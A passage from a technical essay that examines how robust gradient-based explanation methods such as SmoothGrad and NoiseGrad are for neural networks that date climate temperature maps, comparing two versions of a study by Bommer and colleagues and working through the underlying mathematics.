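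The faithfulness results, though not the robustness results, give some support to the idea that averaging loses evidence. On Faithfulness Correlation, the gradient scored 0.77, SmoothGrad 0.67, NoiseGrad 0.51 and FusionGrad 0.35, compared with 0.14 for the random map. Each kind of perturbation lowered the score, and using both lowered it most. Bommer and colleagues suggested that maps from successive years look so alike that smoothing removes the small differences that identify a decade. This mechanism differs from noisy decisions. It depends on how similar the classes are and could operate in data with very little internal variability.

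Bommer and colleagues also preferred the Local Lipschitz Estimate to Average Sensitivity because, they argued, it accounts for the data's internal variability by dividing by the distance between the original and the altered input. But that distance is just the size of the noise the tester added, so it would be the same for data with no internal variability.

### The 2024 results

The journal *Artificial Intelligence for the Earth Systems* accepted a revised version in 2024 with quite different robustness results. For the fully connected network, Bommer and colleagues report that every method scores between 0.85 and 0.93 on both metrics. These are skill scores, so the random map gets 0. SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad still bring no significant gain over the gradient, but NoiseGrad now scores far above the random map. The preprint's abstract contrasted the robust contribution methods with the gradient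 and its averaged variants, but the 2024 abstract describes the gradient-based methods as equally robust.

For the convolutional network the methods still differ considerably:

- The composite form of layer-wise relevance propagation is the most robust, as it was in 2023.
- SmoothGrad and FusionGrad are more robust than the gradient.
- NoiseGrad is less robust than the gradient.
- The positive-only rule does worse than most of the contribution methods, and FusionGrad beats it.

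FusionGrad thus rose from last place to ahead of two contribution methods, the positive-only rule and DeepSHAP. DeepSHAP, which the 2024 version added, approximates Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff fairly among the players who produced it. The positive-only rule fell from second place to behind most of its family.

The explanation of the positive-only rule's robustness also changed. In 2023, the rule was said to be highly robust because it ignores negative contributions, but in 2024 Bommer and colleagues suggest that neglecting negatively contributing neurons makes it less robust on the convolutional network. Each explanation could be true of a different network, but then the fourth step of the original argument isn't a general principle.

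After the revision, NoiseGrad was still less stable than the gradient on the convolutional network. This is the study's best evidence that averaging can reduce stability, and a reason for caution with similar networks. It doesn't show that weight noise is harmful in itself, because FusionGrad also adds noise to the weights, at half the strength, and was more stable than the gradient.

The two networks were trained on the same climate simulations, with the same internal variability, so that variability alone can't explain why the methods affected them differently. NoiseGrad made no significant difference for one network and reduced robustness for the other. FusionGrad helped on the convolutional network, but on the fully connected network it scored within the same narrow range as the other methods. Bommer and colleagues attribute these differences to what the networks learned. The convolutional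 network's explanations highlight groups of neighbouring cells, while the fully connected network's explanations can change from one cell to the next.

They still give internal variability a role, but a smaller one. They now relate the lack of improvement on the fully connected network to the low signal-to-noise ratio of climate data and the variability between ensemble members, which make it hard to choose an effective noise level. Their argument has shifted from why averaging does harm, in 2023, to why it fails to help, in 2024, which leaves open the possibility that a better noise level would have helped. This gives people running these methods on variable data a reason to tune them rather than avoid them, as the earlier argument suggested.

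### Putting both versions on one scale

Part of the difference between the versions comes from the scale. The 2024 skill score is $1 - q_m/q_r$, where $q_m$ is the raw score of the method and $q_r$ that of the random map. The 2023 scores contain the same information in a different form. If $q_{\min}$ is the raw score of the most stable method, they are $s_m = q_{\min}/q_m$ for the method and $s_r = q_{\min}/q_r$ for the random map. Dividing one by the other removes $q_{\min}$:

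$$1 - \frac{q_m}{q_r} = 1 - \frac{s_r}{s_m}$$

So we can convert a 2023 score by dividing the random map's score by it and subtracting the result from 1. For the gradient on Average Sensitivity, this gives 1 − 0.052/0.50, or about 0.90. The other methods come out as follows:

| Method | 2023 score | Converted to the 2024 scale (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only rule | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.91 |
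| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Input times gradient | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| FusionGrad | 0.09 | 0.42 |

Converting the 2023 scores to the new scale removes most of their spread. The positive-only rule looked almost twice as good as the gradient on the old scale, but on the new one it scores 0.94 and the gradient 0.90. These converted values lie in or just above the 0.85 to 0.93 range that Bommer and colleagues report for 2024. The two versions' results for the fully connected network therefore roughly agree for every method without weight noise, and the change of scale explains why the scores look so much closer together.

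The new scale can also make methods look more alike than they are. A skill of 0.93 means the explanation changed 7% as much as the random map, and a skill of 0.85 means it changed 15% as much. An explanation from a method at the bottom of the 2024 range therefore changes about twice as much as one from a method at the top. The bottom method would have scored about 0.47 on the old scale if the top method had scored 1. Bommer and colleagues call the 2024 scores similar, which is accurate relative to random noise. Whether a twofold difference matters depends on how much the map changes in the parts a researcher wants to interpret.

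NoiseGrad and FusionGrad don't fit this pattern. Their converted score is 0.42, but in 2024 they scored at least 0.85. Rescaling can't explain this change, because their movement fell from 58% of the random map's to 15% or less.

The conversion is approximate because the formula holds exactly for a single temperature map, while the published scores are averages over 50. Dividing one average by another gives more weight to the maps on which a method did relatively well than averaging the 50 separate ratios would. The published averages also have standard errors, and shifting both by one standard error in NoiseGrad's favour raises its converted score to 0.54. Only a very strange distribution of scores across the 50 maps would close the remaining gap.

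The Local Lipschitz Estimate shows nearly the same pattern. The converted scores are 0.96 for the positive-only rule, 0.92 for both the gradient and SmoothGrad, and 0.42 for NoiseGrad.

### What changed between the versions

The listed settings don't explain NoiseGrad's recovery, because Bommer and colleagues give the same noise level of 0.25 and 20 draws in both the preprint and the revision. FusionGrad's settings are also unchanged, with input noise of a quarter of the data range, weight noise of 0.125, and 20 draws of each. The only averaging method with a different setting is SmoothGrad, which didn't need to recover. Its noise level fell from half of the data range to a quarter, with 150 draws in both versions.

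The lower noise level might explain why SmoothGrad went from tying with the gradient on the convolutional network to outperforming it. It can't explain FusionGrad's much larger rise on the same network, because FusionGrad's input noise was already at a quarter of the range.

Several other things did change:

- The 2024 version contains a rule for the weight noise. Bommer and colleagues say that they adjusted it so that the network loses at most 5% of its accuracy, following the recommendation of NoiseGrad's inventors. The preprint has no such rule and mentions only an adjustment of the input noise.
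- In 2023 the test set was a random fifth of the data. In 2024 it consisted of eight whole ensemble members, and the other 32 served for training and validation.
- In 2023 they standardised the temperatures with the mean and standard deviation of the full period from 1920 to 2080. In 2024 they computed both from the training data only, separately for each grid point.
- The reported accuracies differ slightly, and in the revision they say that they trained the networks to prevent overfitting and show learning curves.

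The 5% rule is the most suggestive of these. A network that keeps nearly all of its accuracy after the disturbance is still doing much the same job, so its explanations are more likely to resemble the original. But the listed noise level is still 0.25, and it should have fallen if the rule had led to weaker noise. The preprint's noise may already have met the rule, with the authors only writing it down later. The 2024 networks may also tolerate the same noise better, or one of the tables may not match what the authors ran. The two versions don't show which explanation is right.

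The change in results may have come from the software. Bommer and colleagues used an existing library, iNNvestigate, for all the explanation methods except NoiseGrad and FusionGrad, for which they adapted the inventors' code. The results for these two methods changed the most. A correction to the adapted code could explain this, but so could a new network that is less sensitive to weight noise, and both explanations fit equally well.

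Another discrepancy suggests that the revision changed more than the settings tables show. In the preprint, the gradient and all three averaging methods scored well above the random map on Faithfulness Correlation. In the 2024 version, some of this group's skill scores are negative, which means worse than the random map. Neither version's scale can reverse the order of a method and the random map, so the raw results must have changed, even though both versions list the same settings for this metric.

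Bommer and colleagues don't explain NoiseGrad's recovery or discuss the preprint's low scores in the revision, but they do name a GitHub repository for the code. Readers could try to settle the matter by comparing how the code behind each version disturbs the weights and which noise level it passes to NoiseGrad. They could also check whether the code draws new random weights when it recomputes an explanation for an altered input. If it does, the explanation will change even when the input stays the same, and the robustness test will count that as instability. Reusing the same 20 disturbed networks before and after altering the input would remove this effect.

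Retraining is a simpler possible explanation. The standard errors in both versions measure how much the scores vary across the 50 temperature maps, but not how much they would vary if the same network were trained again from a different random start. Bommer and colleagues trained 50 networks of each type to estimate accuracy, so they had the networks needed to check this. If NoiseGrad's score varied widely among those 50 networks, the 2023 and 2024 results might both be ordinary outcomes of the same procedure.

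### The cause was never tested

In both versions, Bommer and colleagues used one dataset with one level of internal variability. Some averaged explanations were unstable, or no better than the gradient, on this highly variable data. To show that the variability was responsible, they would have had to change it and see whether the result changed. They could also have run the same code on less variable data, such as ordinary photographs, which would at least have shown whether their version of NoiseGrad behaves there as its inventors reported.

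A climate ensemble is well suited to the direct test. Subtracting the average of the 40 members, which estimates the forced signal $F_t$, from one member's map leaves its internal variability $V_{m,t}$. One can then build new maps with any amount of variability:

$$T^{(c)}_{m,t} = F_t + c\,V_{m,t}$$

Setting $c = 1$ gives the original maps, $c = 0.5$ halves the strength of the weather, and $c = 2$ doubles it. A researcher would train several networks at each value of $c$, apply the gradient and NoiseGrad with the same noise level and number of draws, and compare their robustness. If internal variability makes NoiseGrad unstable, the gap between the two methods should widen as $c$ grows. If the gap stays the same, the cause is something else, such as the weight noise or the number of draws.

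If the researcher standardised each new dataset separately, reducing the weather would also reduce the standard deviation at each grid point. Dividing by this smaller standard deviation would enlarge the forced signal, so the signal and the weather would both change. Using the original means and standard deviations for every value of $c$ avoids this and keeps the tester's noise of 0.1 equal to the same number of degrees.

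## Checking how much of the data's noise the network has learned

Bommer and colleagues began explaining the unstable averages by claiming that a network trained on noisy data makes noisy decisions. They cited two ocean studies, but neither tested this claim.

### What the ocean studies found

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Clare, Sonnewald and colleagues (2022) trained a network in which each weight is a bell curve of plausible values instead of a single number. The network sorts points in the ocean into six types of circulation, called regimes, using eight inputs such as depth, sea level and wind stress. Picking one value from each bell curve gives an ordinary network, so the researchers could generate many networks and compare their predictions and explanations.

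The network was right for 80% of the points in the Atlantic, which was not in its training data. Its predictions tended to be more uncertain where they were wrong. Most of the errors involved one loosely defined regime, and nearly all the confident errors lay along that regime's borders. So the uncertainty was associated with ambiguous categories. Clare and colleagues didn't vary the noise in the training data, so their results can't show whether noisy data caused the uncertainty.

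Clare and colleagues' explanations are evidence against a later step in the argument, that explanations become unstable because predictions do. On the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, the network predicted the correct regime with high certainty, but for almost every input, the relevance scores varied more between sampled networks there than in the surrounding water. Clare and colleagues called the network "fairly robust" because its weights were more uncertain than its predictions.

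The other cited work is an earlier study of the same six regimes. It applied ordinary networks to a climate simulation in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and compared the predictions for different 20-year periods. Some areas where deep water forms had no consistent regime, which the study attributed to natural variability. But those predictions may have changed because the ocean did, rather than because the networks' weights had absorbed noise. The regimes used as training labels also came from ocean data averaged over about 20 years, which removes much of the short-term variability.

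Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real test in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*. They simulated an electric steel furnace, so they knew how sensitive the output was to each input. They added noise to the training inputs, trained models on them, and compared the models' explanations of clean inputs with the true sensitivities. More noise generally made both the predictions and the gradient explanations worse. But a small amount of noise improved the explanations of a decision-tree model, perhaps by reducing overfitting. Averaging the gradient over the ten nearest data points also worked well with this model, even on noisy data. These results suggest that noisy training data don't always make explanations worse, although the study measured whether explanations were correct, not whether they were stable.

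### A gradient that marks a feature with no signal

Noise in the data can shape an explanation even if the network has learned its task perfectly. Suppose a model has to recover a signal $s$ from two features:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = n + e$$

The first feature, $x_1$, is the signal plus some noise $n$. The second, $x_2$, contains the same noise $n$ and some noise of its own, $e$, but no signal. For example, $x_1$ could be the temperature of a region that is warming and also responds to El Niño, and $x_2$ the temperature of a region that responds only to El Niño. The second region helps the model estimate how much of the first region's warmth came from El Niño and subtract it.

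Let $s$ and $e$ have variance 1 and the shared noise have variance $v$, all independent with mean zero. The linear model with the smallest mean squared error then has the weights

$$w_1 = \frac{1+v}{1+2v}, \qquad w_2 = -\frac{v}{1+2v}$$

| Variance of the shared noise | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Error with both features | Error with feature 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
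| 0.25 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.56 | −0.44 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so when the shared noise is strong, the gradient map marks the second feature almost as heavily as the first, even though the second carries no signal. Using the second feature nearly halves the model's error, so its large weight isn't a training error. But a researcher who read the map as a picture of global warming would wrongly conclude that the second region cools as the planet warms.

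*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) analyses a similar example, building on work by Haufe and colleagues (2014). It distinguishes the filter, the set of weights that extracts the signal, from the pattern, the direction in which the data change when the signal changes. In the example, the filter is $(0.56, -0.44)$ and the pattern is $(1, 0)$. The noise largely determines the filter's direction, because the filter has to cancel the noise.

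We can recover the pattern from the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For the second feature with $v = 4$, this is $0.56 \times 4 - 0.44 \times 5$, which is zero if the coefficients aren't rounded. Kindermans and colleagues also tested individual neurons in a large image classifier and found that directions learned from the data in this way captured more of the relevant information than the weights did, so the problem isn't limited to linear models.

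Contribution methods don't remove the noise either. Suppose two ensemble members have the same signal, $s = 1$, but the shared noise is 2 in one and −2 in the other, with $e = 0$ in both. The inputs are $(3, 2)$ and $(-1, -2)$. Input times gradient gives contributions of about $(1.67, -0.89)$ for the first and $(-0.56, 0.89)$ for the second. Both signs flip even though the signal is the same. The noise mostly cancels when the model adds the contributions, but it remains in the map.

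### Why instability also needs curvature

The gradient in this example is $(0.56, -0.44)$ at every input, so it gets a perfect score on any robustness test, even though noise in the data has affected its values.

A gradient map can become unstable only if the gradient changes from one input to the next, which means that the function has to curve or bend. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked this out for a model with one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth curve. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, and if the input moves by $\delta$, the gradient changes by at most

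$$\max |H''| \; \lVert w \rVert^2 \; \lVert \delta \rVert$$

The first factor is the sharpest curvature of $H$, and the second is the squared length of the weight vector. Noise in the data can affect stability by changing the weights, but the formula has no separate term for it. In this simple model, the values in the gradient map all grow or shrink by the same factor. Dividing each map by its largest value, as Bommer and colleagues do, removes this change. The shape of the map can change only if the network has several neurons that respond to different features and switch at different points.

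Curvature can fall as decisions become less certain. In the earlier example, a grid point warms by 0.2 °C per decade and its weather has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. If the two decades are equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that a temperature comes from the later decade rises by at most 0.2 per degree. Halving the standard deviation to 0.25 °C makes the decisions more certain, but it raises the maximum slope to 0.8 per degree and makes the maximum curvature 16 times as large. A network that has correctly learned how noisy its data are should therefore respond more gently to noisier data. Noisy data make the gradient less stable only if training produces a rougher function than the data justify.

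### When noise makes a network rougher

Training can produce such a function by fitting the noise. Suppose two temperature maps from 2030 and 2040 are almost identical, with a distance of 0.1 between them. A network that predicts 2035 for both can be flat between them. To get both years exactly right, its prediction has to rise 10 years over that distance, an average slope of 100 years per unit.

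Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a model with $p$ adjustable parameters is trained on $n$ examples with $d$ features each, and let $\sigma_y^2$ be the average variance of the correct answer that remains once the input is known. If the model's mean squared error on the training data is below this noise level by at least $\epsilon$, then with high probability

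$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma_y} \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here $\text{Lip}(f)$ is the Lipschitz constant, the function's steepest slope, and $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. So a model that fits the noise must be steep somewhere unless it has very many parameters.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional data, such as points spread evenly over a sphere. On such data, the output of any gently sloping function stays close to its average for nearly all inputs, so the function is very unlikely to match random labels of +1 or −1. The chance that one given function matches all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$, where $L$ is its steepest slope. A model with more parameters can produce more functions, so it is more likely to include a gently sloping one that fits. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that the proof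 needs this assumption because, for functions that aren't too steep, it gives a much tighter limit than a standard bound does.

For the climate networks, the law requires hardly any steepness beyond what the task itself needs. The preprint used 64% of its 6,440 maps for training, or about 4,100. A hypothetical fully connected network with 20 neurons in its first layer has about 274,000 weights there. With 13,680 grid points, the square root in the law is about 14. The theorem scales the answers from −1 to 1, so one unit is about 80 years. The networks' typical error of four to five years is then about 0.06, and $\sigma_y$ can't be much larger, because no model's typical error on new data can be below the noise level. Even for a perfect fit, $\epsilon/\sigma_y$ is at most $\sigma_y$, so the bound is around 0.8. The theorem also scales the inputs to a length of about 1, so a function needs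 a slope of roughly 1 to get from 1920 to 2080.

Sorting maps into exact decades would raise the bound, because maps from 2029 and 2030 can look alike but have different labels. But neighbouring grid points contain much of the same information, so the data have far fewer than 13,680 independent dimensions. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension, and cite estimates that 784-pixel images of handwritten digits have slightly more than 10 effective dimensions. If the climate maps had 100, the square root would fall from 14 to about 1.2.

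The theorem also assumes independent examples, whereas successive years of one climate run share slow ocean patterns. It sets a minimum only for the steepest slope, and Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit every training example while its typical gradient is tiny. A network can also avoid this minimum if training stops once its error reaches the noise level. The climate networks may still be rough, since they can be steeper than the minimum, but the theorem doesn't show that climate data force them to be.

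### When noise makes a network smoother

Noise can also smooth a network if training shows it many noisy versions of the same example. For a linear model, we can calculate this exactly. If we add independent noise with variance $\tau^2$ to every feature and average the squared error over the noise, we get

$$(y - w \cdot x)^2 + \tau^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights. Kindermans and colleagues describe this effect as well known, and Bishop proved in 1995 that training a neural network with a little input noise has a related effect, acting approximately like a penalty on steep gradients. In the two-feature example with $v = 0.25$, adding independent noise of variance 1 to both features shrinks the best weights from $(0.83, -0.17)$ to $(0.45, -0.05)$. The weight on the feature without signal shrinks by a larger proportion.

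A climate ensemble provides this kind of training. With 64% of the maps, the network sees about 26 versions of each year on average, all with the same forced signal but different weather. If $F$ is the forced signal and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the weather, the average squared error of a linear model is

$$(y - w \cdot F)^2 + w^{\top} C\, w$$

The second term is the variance that the weather causes in the prediction. Training therefore penalizes the network for responding to common weather patterns, and the penalty is larger for stronger patterns.

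Whether the data make the network rougher or smoother depends on the pattern. The roughly 4,100 training maps contain many examples of broad patterns such as El Niño, so internal variability should mostly smooth the network's response to them. The data are scarce for fine differences between neighbouring cells. The maps can vary in at most about 4,100 of the 13,680 independent directions, so they don't vary at all in at least about 9,500. Ordinary gradient descent without a weight penalty doesn't change the first layer's weights in those directions, so the weights keep their random starting values there.

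White noise in robustness tests is spread evenly over all directions, so about 70% of its squared length falls in directions where the training maps never vary. A poor score on such a test could therefore come partly from leftover random weights, even if the climate data contained no weather.

### Four checks

A practitioner can start by comparing the network's accuracy on training and test data. If a network assigns 67% of test maps and 69% of training maps to the correct decade, the task is ambiguous, but the network has memorised little. If its training accuracy is 99% instead, it has fitted details that don't carry over to new maps. The error in years is a better measure than the share of correct decades, because the share counts a one-year miss across a decade boundary as a complete failure.

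The test maps should come from whole ensemble members that the network has never seen, as in the 2024 version of the climate study. If they are a random selection of years, as in the 2023 version, a test map from 2031 may have neighbours from 2030 and 2032 of the same run in the training data. A network that memorised the slow weather patterns of that run would then seem to generalise better than it does. Scoring robustness separately on training and test maps, which Bommer and colleagues mixed, could also help show whether memorised weather makes the explanations less stable. If it does, explanations may well be less stable for the maps that the network trained on.

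Retraining shows how much of an explanation depends on chance. The practitioner trains ten or more networks from different random starts, explains each one's output for the same input, and correlates the maps. In the earlier ocean study, the researchers trained 50 networks and found that individual networks gave ambiguous results for all but the strongest features. Clare and colleagues highlighted an input's relevance only where at least three quarters of their sampled networks agreed on its sign. Averaging the maps of retrained networks reduces the dependence on chance. If two networks' maps correlate at 0.3 on average, and their differences are independent, two averages over ten networks each will correlate at about 0.81.

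With an ensemble, researchers can also separate the effect of weather from that of the random starting weights. They can train some networks on members 1 to 16 and others on members 17 to 32, all from the same starting weights. If the explanation maps from these two groups differ more than maps from networks trained on the same members with different starting weights, the weather in the training data has affected the explanations.

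But agreement between models doesn't rule out noise filters. Every well-trained model in the two-feature example would put a weight of about −0.44 on the feature without signal. To find such features, one can compare the gradient with the covariance between each grid point and the network's output. Most of the world warms between 1920 and 2080, so nearly every grid point carries some signal. If a point gets warmer as the predicted year rises but has a negative gradient, the network is probably using it to cancel noise.

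The most direct test of the "noisy decisions" claim is to measure how much predictions vary across ensemble members. The network predicts the year of the 1998 map from each held-out member, and the standard deviation of those predictions measures the spread. Since all members have the same forcing, any spread comes from internal variability. If every prediction is four years too late, the error has some other cause.

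The next step is to test whether explanations are less stable when the network is uncertain. Clare and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a prediction by its entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$. Entropy is 0 when the network gives one decade all the probability, 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two decades, and 3.0 when it splits it evenly among all 20. Bommer and colleagues could have compared the entropy of their 50 scored maps with the robustness of the explanations. If the argument is right, NoiseGrad should do worst relative to the gradient on the high-entropy maps. The comparison should use maps from the same position within a decade, since a map from 2029 will often have high entropy just because it is close to 2030.

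Finally, one can retrain the network with a stronger weight penalty, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. Barnes and colleagues used such a penalty in 2020 in a network that predicts the year from a climate map, and Bommer and colleagues' convolutional network has one in its final layers. The penalty removes leftover random weights and lowers the limit on how much the gradient can change. In the one-layer model, halving the weights cuts this limit to a quarter of its original value and halves it relative to the size of the gradient.

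If a stronger penalty makes the maps steadier without increasing the test error, the lost detail was probably noise that the network had learned. If the test error rises, the penalty has removed something useful. In the two-feature example with $v = 4$, a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ changes the weights from $(0.56, -0.44)$ to $(0.30, -0.20)$. The feature that carries no signal becomes fainter in the map, but the error rises from 0.44 to 0.57 because the model's output contains only 30% of the signal instead of 56%.

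Other ways of making a network less sensitive can improve its explanations in one respect and worsen them in another. Bhusal and colleagues trained image classifiers on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible, which teaches a network to ignore small changes. After this training, the explanations changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. But relative to the change in the network's output, the gradient maps became slightly less stable on all three datasets. Accuracy also fell, from 91% to 81% on small colour photographs. Anyone who retrains a network to get steadier maps should therefore check its accuracy and more than one kind of stability.

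## Choosing how much noise to add to the input

Researchers often have to explain a network they can't retrain, so their main choice with SmoothGrad is the noise level, $\sigma$. In theory, more noise makes the averaged map steadier. But it also changes what the map explains, and with enough noise the evidence for the predicted class can cancel out.

### SmoothGrad explains a blurred network

Suppose we replace a network's score with its average over noisy copies of the input:

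$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[f(x+\xi)\right], \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This blurs the network. The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so the gradient of the blurred network is

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[\nabla f(x+\xi)\right]$$

which is SmoothGrad with unlimited draws. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, state this result and note that with two input features the operation is the Gaussian blur familiar from image editing.

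SmoothGrad is therefore an exact explanation of a different, blurred network, whose scores are the original network's scores averaged over noisy copies of the input. A user can compute these averages to check how much the two networks differ. If the blurred network no longer gives the 2030s the highest score for a map from the 2030s, its gradient is a poor guide to why the original network did.

The result holds only if the average keeps the signs of the derivatives. The formula for SmoothGrad in *BayesGrad* (2018), for example, averages the sizes of the derivatives, which drops their signs. For the function whose slope alternates between 3 and −1, the signed average is 1, the rate at which the function climbs overall, but the average size is 2, which is not the slope of the blurred function.

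Taking absolute values after averaging loses less information, because it removes only the sign of the result. *SmoothGrad* reports that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where an object can be lighter or darker than its background. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign is informative. The sign also matters for temperature maps, because a researcher wants to know whether warming at a grid point raises or lowers the score.

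### Why more noise should mean more stability

Suppose the length of the network's gradient never exceeds $L$. If a tester moves the input by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by $\delta$ too. Where the old and new clouds overlap, they contribute the same gradients to both averages, so only the parts that don't overlap can change the map. For two bell-shaped clouds with noise level $\sigma$, that share is at most $\lVert\delta\rVert / (\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The average loses this share of gradients on one side and gains an equal share on the other, and no gradient is longer than $L$. So

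$$\lVert \nabla f_\sigma(x+\delta) - \nabla f_\sigma(x) \rVert \;\le\; 2L \cdot \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}} \;=\; \frac{L\sqrt{2/\pi}}{\sigma}\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

Since $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ is about 0.80, the averaged map changes by at most $0.80\,L/\sigma$ per unit of change in the input. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this limit.

*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) gives the same bound with 0.5 in place of 0.80, which is too small. For the V-shaped function $L|x|$, the slope jumps from $-L$ to $L$ at zero, and the blurred slope rises there at a rate of $0.80\,L/\sigma$. The paper's conclusion that the bound shrinks as $\sigma$ grows still holds. Wang and colleagues derive another bound, $2F/\sigma^2$, for any network whose score always stays between $-F$ and $F$, however steep the network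 is.

Neither limit implies that averaging helps at every input. For the function that rises and then stays flat, increasing the noise makes the map less stable before making it more stable. At a noise level of 0.05, almost no draws reach the rising part and the slope stays at zero. At 0.3, the slope, which was perfectly stable without averaging, changes by up to 0.09. At 3, it changes by only about 0.001.

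The climate study's noise was at the high end, where the limit is low. Internal variability does not appear in the formula. It could matter through $L$ if noisy data made the network steeper, but noisy data won't necessarily do that. In *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, Galinkin (2022) cites Agarwal and colleagues when writing that robustness is "sensitive to variance in the data". But Agarwal and colleagues changed the variance of the added noise and used the same data about company bankruptcies throughout.

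The averaged map should in theory be even steadier under the random test noise that Bommer and colleagues used, because a random perturbation is rarely in the worst direction. The map's squared sensitivities to all the features add up to at most $L^2/\sigma^2$, so to a first approximation, test noise with standard deviation $\tau$ in each cell changes the map by at most about $L\tau/\sigma$. With $\tau = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 5$, that is $0.02L$.

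Yet in 2023 SmoothGrad only tied with the gradient on the fully connected network. One possible cause is sampling error, because the bound assumes unlimited draws. Another is scaling, because the averaged map can be much shorter than $L$, and dividing each map by its largest value then magnifies the changes that remain.

Other tests support the theory more. Wang and colleagues searched for small changes to images that would alter the explanation as much as possible without changing the predicted class. On most of their measures, SmoothGrad's maps changed less than those of the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Agarwal and colleagues added noise of 0.1 to tables with 2 to 15 features and found that the change in SmoothGrad's maps approached zero as the number of draws grew.

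### Evidence that cancels around a peak

A network that dates temperature maps by decade has classes that follow one another in time. As the world warms, the probability it assigns to the 2030s rises, peaks and then falls as the 2040s become more likely. A simple model of this probability is $e^{-x^2/2}$, where $x$ is the position along the warming trend, measured from the middle of the decade in units of the peak's width. At $x = 1$, the map is past the peak and the slope is −0.61, so a little more warming lowers the probability.

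Blurring turns the peak into a lower and wider one, with slope

$$f'_\sigma(x) = -\frac{x}{(1+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}\; e^{-x^2/(2(1+\sigma^2))}$$

| Noise level | Slope at $x = 1$ | Draws on the other side of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.61 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.48 | 2% |
| 1 | −0.28 | 16% |
| 2 | −0.08 | 31% |
| 5 | −0.007 | 42% |

Draws that land on the other side of the peak, where more warming raises the probability, have positive slopes that cancel the negative ones. Many other draws land so far from the peak that the slope is almost zero.

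The faded slope looks very stable when its change is measured in raw values. If the input moves from 1 to 1.1, the slope changes by 0.006 without blurring and by 0.0007 with a noise level of 5. But relative to the slope, the change is 1% without blurring and 10% with it. A metric that scales each map can therefore rate the blurred explanation as less stable.

Bommer and colleagues suggested that noise might push a map into a different decade, so that the average loses evidence for the true class. The peak shows how this can happen, but it doesn't support their emphasis on internal variability, because more variable data would make this problem smaller at a fixed noise level. More variable weather makes decades harder to tell apart, so a well-trained network should have wider peaks. If the peak were twice as wide, a noise level of 1 would reduce the slope one width from the centre by 21% instead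 of 55%.

Cancellation should also affect the first and last decades less, because each has a neighbour on only one side. Suppose the probability of the last decade rises along a cumulative bell curve and stays high. At $x = 1$, a noise level of 5 reduces its slope from 0.24 to 0.08, a loss of two thirds, compared with about 99% for the middle decade. If this kind of cancellation affected the climate study, its SmoothGrad maps should be least faithful for the middle decades. Bommer and colleagues could check this by scoring the decades separately.

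The cancellation also depends on which output the researcher explains. The logarithm of the peaked probability is $-x^2/2$, with slope $-x$, so averaging the slope over symmetric noise gives −1 at $x = 1$ for any noise level. A tent-shaped score, $-|x|$, is closer to what a rectifier network might produce before converting its scores to probabilities. Averaging changes its slope at $x = 1$ from −1 to −0.68 at a noise level of 1 and to −0.16 at a noise level of 5, which is still far less shrinkage than the probability's slope undergoes.

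A researcher could instead explain the predicted year, which should keep rising as the map gets warmer. The noisy inputs then can't fall on opposite sides of a peak, because there is no peak.

### What a percentage of the range means

The usual advice is to set $\sigma$ to 10% to 20% of the input range, the difference between the largest and smallest input values. This advice comes from *SmoothGrad*, which evaluated maps from a large photograph classifier by eye. The paper compared noise levels on five pictures of gazelles to find maps that were sharp but still followed the structure of the image. It also warned that the ideal level depends on the input. The advice still guides practice. For example, Bacha and George used 10% when they applied SmoothGrad to make their heatmaps more visually appealing.

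Nobody measured robustness in that comparison, and the climate study used far more noise, at 50% of the range in the preprint and 25% in the 2024 version. The difference is even greater than it looks, because the same percentage of the range can be a stronger perturbation for some data than for others.

As an illustration, suppose that pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while standardised temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 and span −5 to 5. In multiples of the data's own standard deviation, the noise would be:

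| Noise as a share of the range | Evenly spread pixels | Standardised temperatures from −5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | 1 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.87 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 5 |

The 50% setting would thus add noise five times as large as the natural spread of temperatures, including the warming trend. A temperature map with that much noise would look like static, whereas a photograph with 20% noise is grainy but recognisable.

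A span of −5 to 5 is plausible for this much data. The climate dataset has 6,440 maps of 13,680 cells each, or about 88 million values. If these were independent draws from a standard bell curve, the most extreme would be near ±5.6 across the dataset and near ±4 in a single map. The same percentage therefore adds more noise when the range comes from the whole dataset instead of one map, and the range keeps growing as the dataset grows.

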